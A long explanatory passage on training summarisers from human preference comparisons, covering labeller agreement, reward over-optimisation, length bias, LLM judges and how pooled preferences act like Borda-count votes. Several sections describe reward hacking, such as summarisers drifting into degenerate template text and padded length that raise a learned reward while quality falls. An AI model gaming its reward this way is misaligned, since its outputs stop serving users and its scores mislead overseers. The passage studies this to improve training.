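- **Purpose:** whether it serves the same purpose as the post
- **Concision:** whether it is short and to the point
- **Style:** whether it is written in the same style as the post

Labellers were to give more weight to the criteria near the top, but the instructions said there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another. Labellers would learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback. So part of the definition existed only in the researchers' judgement, and labellers had to infer it from corrections.

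The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing the instructions. New labellers then completed paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could continue. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, because ambiguities are harder to notice afterwards.

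The researchers kept supervising the labellers throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare people's answers and discuss the differences with them. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and sometimes had video calls with the researchers. The researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the roughly 80 contractors earned an hourly wage however many summaries they judged. They therefore had less reason to rush.

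Even with this training, labellers could disagree about how to balance the criteria. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worried that she would cry while trying on dresses, because her mother had left when she was 14, and offend her future mother-in-law. She was also struggling to organise her bridal party. Summary A said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues considered A inaccurate, because she hadn't expressed such doubts about the dresses, but B left out much of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

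The researchers picked this example to show the trade-off, so it is harder to judge than a typical pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, seven answers split four to three in favour of A would put A's reward 0.29 above B's. With only one answer, whether A or B won would depend on who was asked.

### How often people agreed

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement by how often two people preferred the same summary. They left out cases involving a researcher if either person had no preference. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

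| Who made the choices | Agreement | Which comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | 77% (±2) | Two summaries from the 1.3B imitation model |
| Two researchers | 73% (±4) | Two summaries from the 1.3B imitation model |
| Two labellers | 72% | Comparisons used to train the reward model |

Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margins of error, so it doesn't show that labellers applied the researchers' standard better than the researchers did. Across all the training comparisons, the estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was 73%.

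Agreement also depended on which summaries were compared. Two researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, which were between two varied summaries from the same trained summariser. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the initial disagreement may have come from details that one person had missed, but people can also give way to each other in a discussion.

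Using the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeller had independently matched the researcher 72% of the time, the majority would have done so 81% of the time. The actual improvement may have been smaller because some pairs are difficult for everyone, or because the researcher could as easily have chosen the other summary.

Despite this improvement, most pairs received only one label, because the researchers wanted as many labelled comparisons as possible. Labelling every pair three times would have meant a third as many pairs for the same number of judgements. Their other attempts to improve the data also suggested that labelling more pairs was valuable, even if some labels were noisy. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the others did not help the reward model, and removing answers given with low confidence made it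 less accurate.

### What the labellers preferred

In the main test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the original posters had written. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3B model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Training on feedback therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

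The 6.7B model trained on feedback did better still, winning about 70% of the time. But labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the summarisers learned to write up to the maximum length. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labeller's choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and their relative lengths. It predicted that the 6.7B model would win about 65% of the time if the summaries were equally long.

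A preference for longer summaries can be reasonable, since they can cover more. The right length depends on what the summary is for, and Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. Someone deciding whether to open a post might want ten words, while someone who will never read the post might want all 48 tokens.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7B feedback model scored higher than the imitation models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries a 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% of the 6.7B imitation model's summaries and 23% of the reference summaries.

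The improvement also carried over to news articles, which the summariser had not been trained to summarise. On CNN/Daily Mail, the 6.7B feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, and a model of the same size trained to imitate Reddit summaries averaged 4.41. The news reference summaries averaged 5.54 but were nearly twice as long as the feedback model's, and OpenAI says the feedback model scored higher after adjusting for length. The first three sentences of the article scored higher than all three, at 6.23.

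These results don't establish that comparisons are the best use of a labeller's time. The feedback took thousands of hours to collect, whereas the imitation models had only summaries written by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labellers spend the same time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the advantage over the imitation models might have come from paying trained people to think carefully about summaries, rather than from using comparisons.

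### What close supervision fixed

The agreement rates are the best evidence that closer supervision of the labellers fixed the 2019 mismatch. The percentages from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because choosing among four summaries leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between two. But in 2019 labellers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, and in 2020 that gap had disappeared. The researchers also agreed with the labellers' choices in the main test 73% of the time, so the summariser did not succeed only by meeting a standard that the labellers alone held.

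The 6.7B feedback model copied slightly less from Reddit posts than the imitation model of the same size. On a measure based on pairs of adjacent words, its summaries had a 46% overlap with the posts, compared with 49% for the imitation model. Labellers now gave poor ratings to sentences simply copied from a post.

Better supervision may not be the only reason for this. The 2020 summarisers were larger and started from models that had learned to write summaries in their own words, and the researchers had removed many poor reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had found that starting from an imitation model reduced the copying of whole Reddit sentences from 71% to 6%. Yet for 80% of posts, their labellers preferred the summariser that copied more. A better starting point could therefore reduce copying without making the labellers' choices reflect what the researchers wanted.

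### Whose standard the reward represents

Close supervision makes the reward model better at representing the researchers' standard, but the experiment did not test whether users share that standard. Labellers supplied the judgements in the main results on behalf of an unnamed general reader. Even the criterion of purpose refers to what the writer of the post wanted, such as advice, rather than what a particular reader needs.

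If the researchers had used the same procedure for the company article, they would have had to decide which two of the three items best captured its essence. Suppose they chose the layoffs and the profits. An investor working as a labeller might prefer a summary with the profits and the recall, but the researchers would correct her during training, and she could lose the job if she kept choosing it. The agreement rate would rise as she learned to ignore what she wanted as a reader. This helps make the labels consistent, but it removes information that a personalised summariser would need.

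OpenAI acknowledged that learning from feedback is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be". Stiennon and colleagues thought that deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward, but warned that tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour would need much more care. They wrote that the researchers' own labels would probably not be an appropriate standard for those tasks, and that people from the groups the system affects should help define good behaviour and work as labellers.

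Of the 21 labellers who answered the researchers' survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. A broader group of labellers could notice things the researchers had missed, but the reward model would still combine everyone's preferences into one score for each summary.

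## What happens when the learned reward is pushed too far

A reward model that ranks ordinary summaries well can still become unreliable when a summariser trains on its scores for too long. The reward keeps rising after the summaries have stopped getting better, which researchers call over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues ran an experiment to find out when this begins.

### Weakening the KL penalty

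They trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their 1.3B reward model, which they had fitted to nearly three quarters of their comparisons. Each summariser had a different β, the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each one's summaries with the reference summaries.

Training with a strong penalty improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that labellers would choose the new summaries more and more often, but labellers began to choose them less. By the end, the model's scores were negatively correlated with summary quality.

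Fairly small changes in β moved the summariser far from the starting model. Cutting β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Because the KL divergence is an average of logarithms, a value of 3.8 means a typical summary from the trained summariser is about 45 times as likely as it was under the starting model. At 19, it is nearly 180 million times as likely. The most over-optimised summariser that Stiennon and colleagues describe had a KL divergence of about 250, which corresponds to a ratio with more than 100 digits. The 6.7B summariser from their main experiment, which labellers liked, had a KL divergence of 14.

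The paper's appendix includes some summaries written at 250. In one post, somebody had left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement was spending all day watching Netflix. The summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a misspelt plea for help. Most of the other summaries follow the same template, whether the post is about a landlord who won't repair a fridge or a roommate who keeps the rent. Somebody stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the writer begs for help.

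Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still reflect the rough gist of the post. The details are less reliable. One person had been laid off almost a year earlier, was in debt and couldn't find the motivation to look for work. The summariser described this person as a "kid" who was putting off the job search for medical reasons, which the reference summary doesn't mention.

The pleas for help may have grown out of a small error in the reward model. Most posts in the collection asked for advice, so a summary that ended with a question was usually faithful. In a separate test, the researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. A 1.3B reward model scored the version with the added question higher about 66% of the time, while a 6.7B model did so only about 25% of the time.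 This error does little harm on an ordinary post, but a summariser trained on it for long enough could learn to put a plea for help in every summary.

### Optimising ROUGE in the same way

Stiennon and colleagues also tested optimising for ROUGE. They used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n summaries of a post and a scoring function picks the one with the highest score. This requires no training, so it is a simple way to compare scoring functions. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and they went up to 2,048 summaries per post.

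As n grew, people's preference for the summaries that ROUGE picked peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than their preference for those picked by any of the three reward models tested. It also seemed to fall much faster after that. Over-optimisation therefore also happens with rewards that aren't learned, and the learned rewards withstood more optimisation.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summarisers improved. When both summaries in a pair came from an imitation model, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. This fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from the summariser trained on human feedback. The 6.7B reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from about 70% to 62%. But labellers also agreed less with each other on those pairs, so part of that fall was probably because the pairs were harder to judge.

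### Why high scores become misleading

Suppose a model writes 100 equally good summaries of the company article, and the reward model scores each with a small random error. The summary with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. If the summaries differ in quality, the top-scoring one will usually be good and also have a positive error, so its score will overstate how good it is.

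Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this effect. (Leo Gao is not the Gao who worked on APRIL.) They treat the score as the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution, a summary that scores s points above average is on average better by

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

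If the two variances are equal, a summary that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But this form can't explain why summaries get worse, because under this formula a higher score always means a better summary on average, even if the gain in quality is only half the gain in score.

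Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the summaries change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons that the reward model trained on, it may learn that longer is better without limit. Training then makes the answers longer than any in those comparisons, to the point where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to be the main cause of the decline.

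The 2020 reward models were accurate close to their training data, which fits this explanation. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred that version 84% of the time. But these tests all used variations on ordinary summaries, and reinforcement learning can lead a summariser to produce text unlike them.

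### The shape of the decline

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions, and defined its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against these smaller models and tracked the gold score. The tasks covered a broad range of instructions, not only summarising.

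They measured how far the optimised model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The starting model's average score is 0. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

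For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n determines d. The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Summaries to choose from (n) | d | True quality of the one chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 180,000 | 3.33 | 0 |

When the summary with the highest reward-model score is chosen, quality peaks at about 43 candidates. With 180,000 candidates, the chosen summary is no better than one picked at random, although it scores higher than the one chosen from 43. A developer who saw only the scores would not notice the decline.

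Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, so the larger values tested a real prediction. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell more slowly as KL divergence increased than it did with best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at the same reward model score. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking optimisation within one method, but not for comparing methods.

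The main weakness of the experiment is that its ground truth, the gold model, was also a reward model. The experiment measures how a small model's scores diverge from those of a larger model with the same kind of architecture, and the two may share mistakes that a person would notice. Gao and colleagues also point out that labels can differ from what people want, and that their set-up leaves out this source of error. If the gold model undervalued the product recall, a summariser that never mentioned it could still get an excellent gold score.

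Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's choices between texts to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

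### Length as a shortcut

In the 2020 experiment, labellers edited summaries to improve them. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When an edit made the summary longer, people and the reward model both favoured the edited version about 89% of the time. The reward model therefore favoured length more than people did. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7B summariser's advantage over the imitation model of the same size. The 48-token limit kept the summariser from making its summaries much longer.

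Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied tasks that leave room for longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer general questions, answer technical questions and hold dialogues. To separate length from quality, they grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of any gain came from a shift to longer answers.

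They then trained the models again with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length reward is highest when the answer is exactly the target length, which ranges from 120 to 250 tokens depending on the task. A panel of language models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Task | Length before and after training on the learned reward | Reward gain not due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length reward |
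|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three tasks. The judges may have preferred long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't fully explain the result. On general questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

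Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this result. Repetition would move the model far from its starting point, so the easiest way to write more was to add description. Without the penalty, the model trained on length won 53% of comparisons on general questions and 51% in dialogue.

None of the three tasks was summarising, and an answer to a question has more reason to be long than a summary does. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any test that measures only how often people or models prefer the trained system. On general questions, a reward that ignored the content almost matched the 58% win rate achieved with the reward model, so that win rate alone doesn't show that the reward model learned what makes an answer good.

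### Whether any proxy is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) asked whether a developer could choose an imperfect proxy that is unhackable, meaning that raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies that choose actions at random according to some set of probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving everything the same score.

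Proxies that are equivalent to the true reward, such as the true reward multiplied by 2, are an exception. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the condition for being unhackable as very restrictive, because a non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

The company article shows why this is so demanding. Suppose the employee values a summary covering layoffs and the recall at 8, one covering layoffs and profits at 6, and one covering profits and the recall at 4. A proxy that scores them 8, 5 and 4 ranks all three correctly and is wrong about only one, by one point.

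One summariser always covers the layoffs and the profits. It scores 5 on the proxy and is worth 6 to the employee. Another covers the layoffs and the recall 45% of the time, and the profits and the recall the other 55%. It averages 5.8 on both measures. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy score by 0.8 but lowers the value to the employee by 0.2.

If each summariser had to write the same summary every time, this couldn't happen, because the proxy ranks the three summaries correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies like these, and for any finite set of random ones. But a language model chooses its words at random, so the stricter result applies to the full range of summarisers that training could produce. One training run passes through only a small part of that range. The theorem shows that a proxy can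 mislead somewhere in the range, but not whether a particular run will reach that point or how much harm it would do.

The definition is also strict, because it counts any loss. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser one. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and it counts reward hacking only when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the best-of-n table, quality starts to fall after 43 summaries, but by this definition reward hacking begins only beyond about 180,000. The looser definition is lenient for a summariser, since a developer would want to stop when quality peaks.

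### Holding the summariser back

The KL penalty is the standard protection against pushing the learned reward too far. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not change the gold score at a given distance. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the start, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

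When Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the penalty, answers to general questions shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but dialogue replies did not get shorter. On every task, the judges preferred the standard model's answers, choosing those from the model trained with the stronger penalty in 43% to 45% of comparisons. The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty for length from the reward, but on two of the three tasks the reward then did not rise during training. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning stage brought answers back to their original length.

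Changing how the reward model learned was more promising. One change cut the correlation between reward and length on general questions from 0.72 to 0.35 without making the reward model less accurate. Another balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This removed the correlation on that task but reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. For methods that train directly on preferences, Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and might make it worse.

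Limiting how far a summariser is optimised against the learned reward helps only if somebody knows when to apply the limit. Stiennon and colleagues could find the point after which further optimisation made summaries worse only by paying labellers for new judgements.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality rose higher before it fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger summariser gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

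For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by only about 1.8%.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much more optimisation extra comparisons can support. In their theory, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K. The average improvement over the starting model can't exceed

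σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The second term in the brackets comes from a simple limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about any others, so the best possible strategy is to pick the best of those 2M. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

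To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each one, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. This peak rose in line with the square root of log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Log M fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when they randomly reversed a third of the labels.

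The increase is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labelling by 500 but the square root of log M by only 1.4. The theory also suggests that the KL limit should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3. A developer can use this to adjust a limit that already works, but not to choose the first one, because nobody knows p for a real task. As in the 2022 experiment, a model stood in for people, and the researchers sampled or reweighted existing responses instead of training a new policy. They list both human preferences and policy training as future work.

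### Fresh comparisons and several reward models

If the trouble comes from summaries unlike those in the comparisons, the developer can collect new comparisons of the summaries that training now produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate what this might achieve. Suppose the developer divides the distance d into k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one. Each step then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of these come to

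d(α − β log d + β log k)

So the gain from refreshing the reward model is βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, a single reward model gives a final quality of about 3.1, and four in succession give about 7.2. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Refreshing also doesn't reduce the effect of ordinary luck on high scores, which they associate with α.

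Some direct evidence comes from summarising, where labellers preferred the summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained with online collection. In 2020, about two thirds of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues added for their final reward model involved summaries from systems trained against the previous reward model. Their published curve, in which preference rises and then falls, is for the earlier reward model, so it doesn't show how much further a summariser could have been optimised against the final one.

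Another approach is to train several reward models and give a summary a high reward only if they all score it highly. If three models score a strange summary 3, 3 and 0, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. According to Aouad and colleagues, such ensembles can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. The title of one study they cite, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This is to be expected if the reward models learn from the same comparisons, because they may all overrate long summaries, and then even the lowest score is too high.

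### A language model as the judge

A developer can also skip the human comparisons and have a large language model judge the summaries, sometimes with a rubric, a written list of criteria. New judgements are then cheap, and the criteria can be changed without hiring anyone. But the judge's score is still a proxy for what the user wants, and training still pushes the summariser towards summaries that the judge overrates.

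Feng and Jiang (2025) trained a summariser this way in *SUMFORU*. It reads up to 50 Amazon reviews of a product and a short description of a shopper, then writes two or three sentences for that shopper and rates the product's suitability for them from 1 to 10. Another language model wrote each description from the shopper's past reviews. The summariser, which has 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate summaries by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Qwen3-235B then compared several of the summariser's attempts at each summary, and these judgements provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

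Feng and Jiang had two language models evaluate the result: Qwen3-235B itself, and gpt-oss-120b, which had played no part in the training.

| Judge and criterion | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B: fits the shopper | 0.551 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-235B: faithful to the reviews | 0.531 | 0.429 |
| gpt-oss-120b: fits the shopper | 0.452 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-120b: faithful to the reviews | 0.532 | 0.642 |

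The largest gain is on the criterion that the reward targeted, as scored by the model that supplied the reward. The outside judge's scores show a gain only half as large on that criterion. On faithfulness, one judge's scores rose after reinforcement learning and the other's fell. If Qwen3-235B's scores are right, training made the summaries more pleasing to the shopper but somewhat less accurate, which is what over-optimisation would look like here.

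Using a measure that did not depend on a language model's opinion, Feng and Jiang compared the summariser's suitability scores with the true ones. Reinforcement learning barely reduced the average error, from 1.11 to 1.08, and the share of scores within one point of the truth fell slightly, from 77.2% to 76.4%. So the summaries seemed to fit the shopper much better, but the summariser got almost no better at predicting what the shopper would think of the product.

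Feng and Jiang acknowledge a "circular dependency" in using language models both to train and to evaluate. They also asked three people to rank the four systems' summaries for ten products. The annotators put the reinforcement learning summary first 80% of the time, which is encouraging for such a small test. But they were judging on behalf of a shopper they knew only from a description. They also rated trustworthiness only for the summary they had ranked first, so their answers can't settle the judges' disagreement about faithfulness. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues, Feng and Jiang did not vary the strength of the training, so it is unclear how close their summariser was to its peak or whether it had passed it.

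## When readers disagree or contradict themselves

The experiments on over-optimisation gave each summary a single true quality, as if every reader agreed about it. But when many people compare the same two summaries, they often disagree. Suppose 60% choose summary A and 40% choose summary B. Perhaps everyone prefers A and some chose B by mistake. Perhaps 60% always want A and the rest always want B. Or perhaps each person's preference changes with the time of day or the wording of the question.

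Collecting more answers helps only with random mistakes. With ten answers, the observed share of readers who prefer summary A is typically about 15 percentage points from the true share, and with 1,000 it is about 1.5 points off. If everyone prefers A, the mistakes cancel out and A clearly wins. If readers want different things, 1,000 answers measure the size of each group accurately but don't produce a summary that suits both.

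Asking the same people again can distinguish the three explanations. The table assumes that nobody remembers their earlier answer. In the last row, everyone wants a short summary (A) before work and a longer one (B) in the evening, and people receive 60% of the questions before work.

| Reason for the 60–40 split | Same answer when asked again at once | Same answer at the other time of day |
|---|---|---|
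| Everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 40% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| 60% always want A and 40% always want B | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone wants A before work and B in the evening | 100% | 0% |

Developers seldom ask twice. In the 2020 OpenAI experiment most pairs received one label, and data of that kind can't show which row applies.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often people repeat their own judgments. Ten people who had compared chatbot answers to their own questions judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Someone who picks the answer she prefers 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat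 her choice 68% of the time. However, the test was small, and some people may really have changed their minds in three days.

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites a somewhat higher figure for choices involving risk, which people repeat about 75–85% of the time. It attributes the inconsistency to errors in answering and to preferences that depend on the person's state.

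*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers don't express a preference. It draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave almost random answers when asked about certain political issues months apart. Other people form a preference only when asked, and how the question is asked influences it. They may choose one option over another but give the rejected one a higher rating.

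In two collections of ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Collecting more of these ratings would have averaged out purely random errors, but it would not have corrected this lean. However, judgements of harm are more contested than most judgements of summaries, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one text is clearly better.

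Repeating a question also doesn't show whether people understand it differently. In 2020 the most important criterion was whether a summary captured the essence of a post. One labeller might think the essence was the main event and another might think it was the question the writer was asking, yet each could give the same answer every time. Clearer instructions would settle this disagreement, but not the one between the employee and the investor, who want different summaries.

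### Pooling the employee and the investor

The employee and the investor who read the company article consistently disagree about which summary is better. The summary of layoffs and the recall is worth 4 points more to the employee than the summary of profits and the recall, so under the Bradley-Terry formula she chooses it with probability 0.982. The gap is reversed for the investor, who chooses it with probability 0.018. If a developer pools equal numbers of their comparisons, each summary is preferred in about half of them, so a reward model trained on the pooled data will give the two summaries about the same score.

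| Pair | Employee chooses the first | Investor chooses the first | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and recall, or profits and recall | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| Layoffs and recall, or layoffs and profits | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| Layoffs and profits, or profits and recall | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.5 |

The reward model fits these comparisons best by giving all three summaries the same reward. It would do the same if the readers didn't care which summary they got. Training on this reward doesn't push the summariser towards any of the three. If it started by writing them equally often, each reader would keep getting summaries worth 6 to her on average, although her favourite is worth 8.

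If the mixture is uneven, with employees supplying 60% of the comparisons, the best-fitting rewards put the employees' favourite about 0.47 above the investors' favourite. Every reader sees a gap of 4 in one direction or the other, but the fitted rewards make this disagreement look like a mild preference that everyone shares. Even this small gap has a large effect on the output. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the summariser that maximises the penalised reward writes the employees' favourite 90% of the time and the investors' favourite less than 1% of the time.

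### Comparisons as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out in general what a reward model learns from a mixed population. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering or which instructions they followed. They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others.

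The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any summary any reward. Fitting the formula makes each summary's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, so a summary that wins more often on average gets a higher reward.

This can have odd results. Suppose 60% of readers are employees and 40% are investors, and they compare three summaries without making mistakes: one of the layoffs, one of the profits, and a clumsily written version of the profits summary. The employees rank the layoffs summary first, the profits summary second and the clumsy version last. The investors rank the profits summary first, the clumsy version second and the layoffs summary last.

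| Summary | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Profits | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Profits, clumsy version | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The profits summary gets the highest reward, although most readers prefer the layoffs summary. If the developer had left out the clumsy version, the layoffs summary would have got the highest reward. A summary's reward can therefore depend on which other summaries are in the comparisons.

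The employees could also get the layoffs summary ranked first by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the clumsy version to the well-written one, the profits summary's average would fall to 40%, below that of the layoffs summary. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for rewarding this tactic. Labellers on an hourly wage have little reason to try it, but users who want better summaries for themselves might.

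### What a comparison leaves out

A vote also doesn't show how much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grants out. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but others may miss information they need to afford college.

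Suppose that 60% of readers value summary X at 1 and summary Y at 0, while 40% value X at 0 and Y at 3. If nobody makes mistakes, X wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though the average value across all readers is 1.2 for Y and 0.6 for X.

More comparisons would not help. If the 40% valued Y at 0.5 instead of 3, they would still give the same answer to every comparison, but Y's average value would be only 0.2, lower than X's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by average value.

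Readers' mistakes can preserve some information about how much they care. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60% who prefer X would choose it only 73% of the time, because they care only a little, while the 40% who prefer Y would choose it 95% of the time. Y would then win 54% of all comparisons. But this works only if people make fewer mistakes when they care more, by about as much as the formula assumes.

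Another option is to collect numerical ratings, because a model fitted to them by least squares would learn their average. But people in the 2019 OpenAI experiments found it hard to rate consistently, and two readers may mean different things by a 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following the strongest preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons do rank options by their average value when people's values for every option vary around the average in the same way, independently of one another. Ordinary random error meets these conditions, but the employee's and the investor's values don't, because they differ widely for two of the summaries and are equal for the third.

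### A reward model that outputs a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each option a range of possible values instead of one. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

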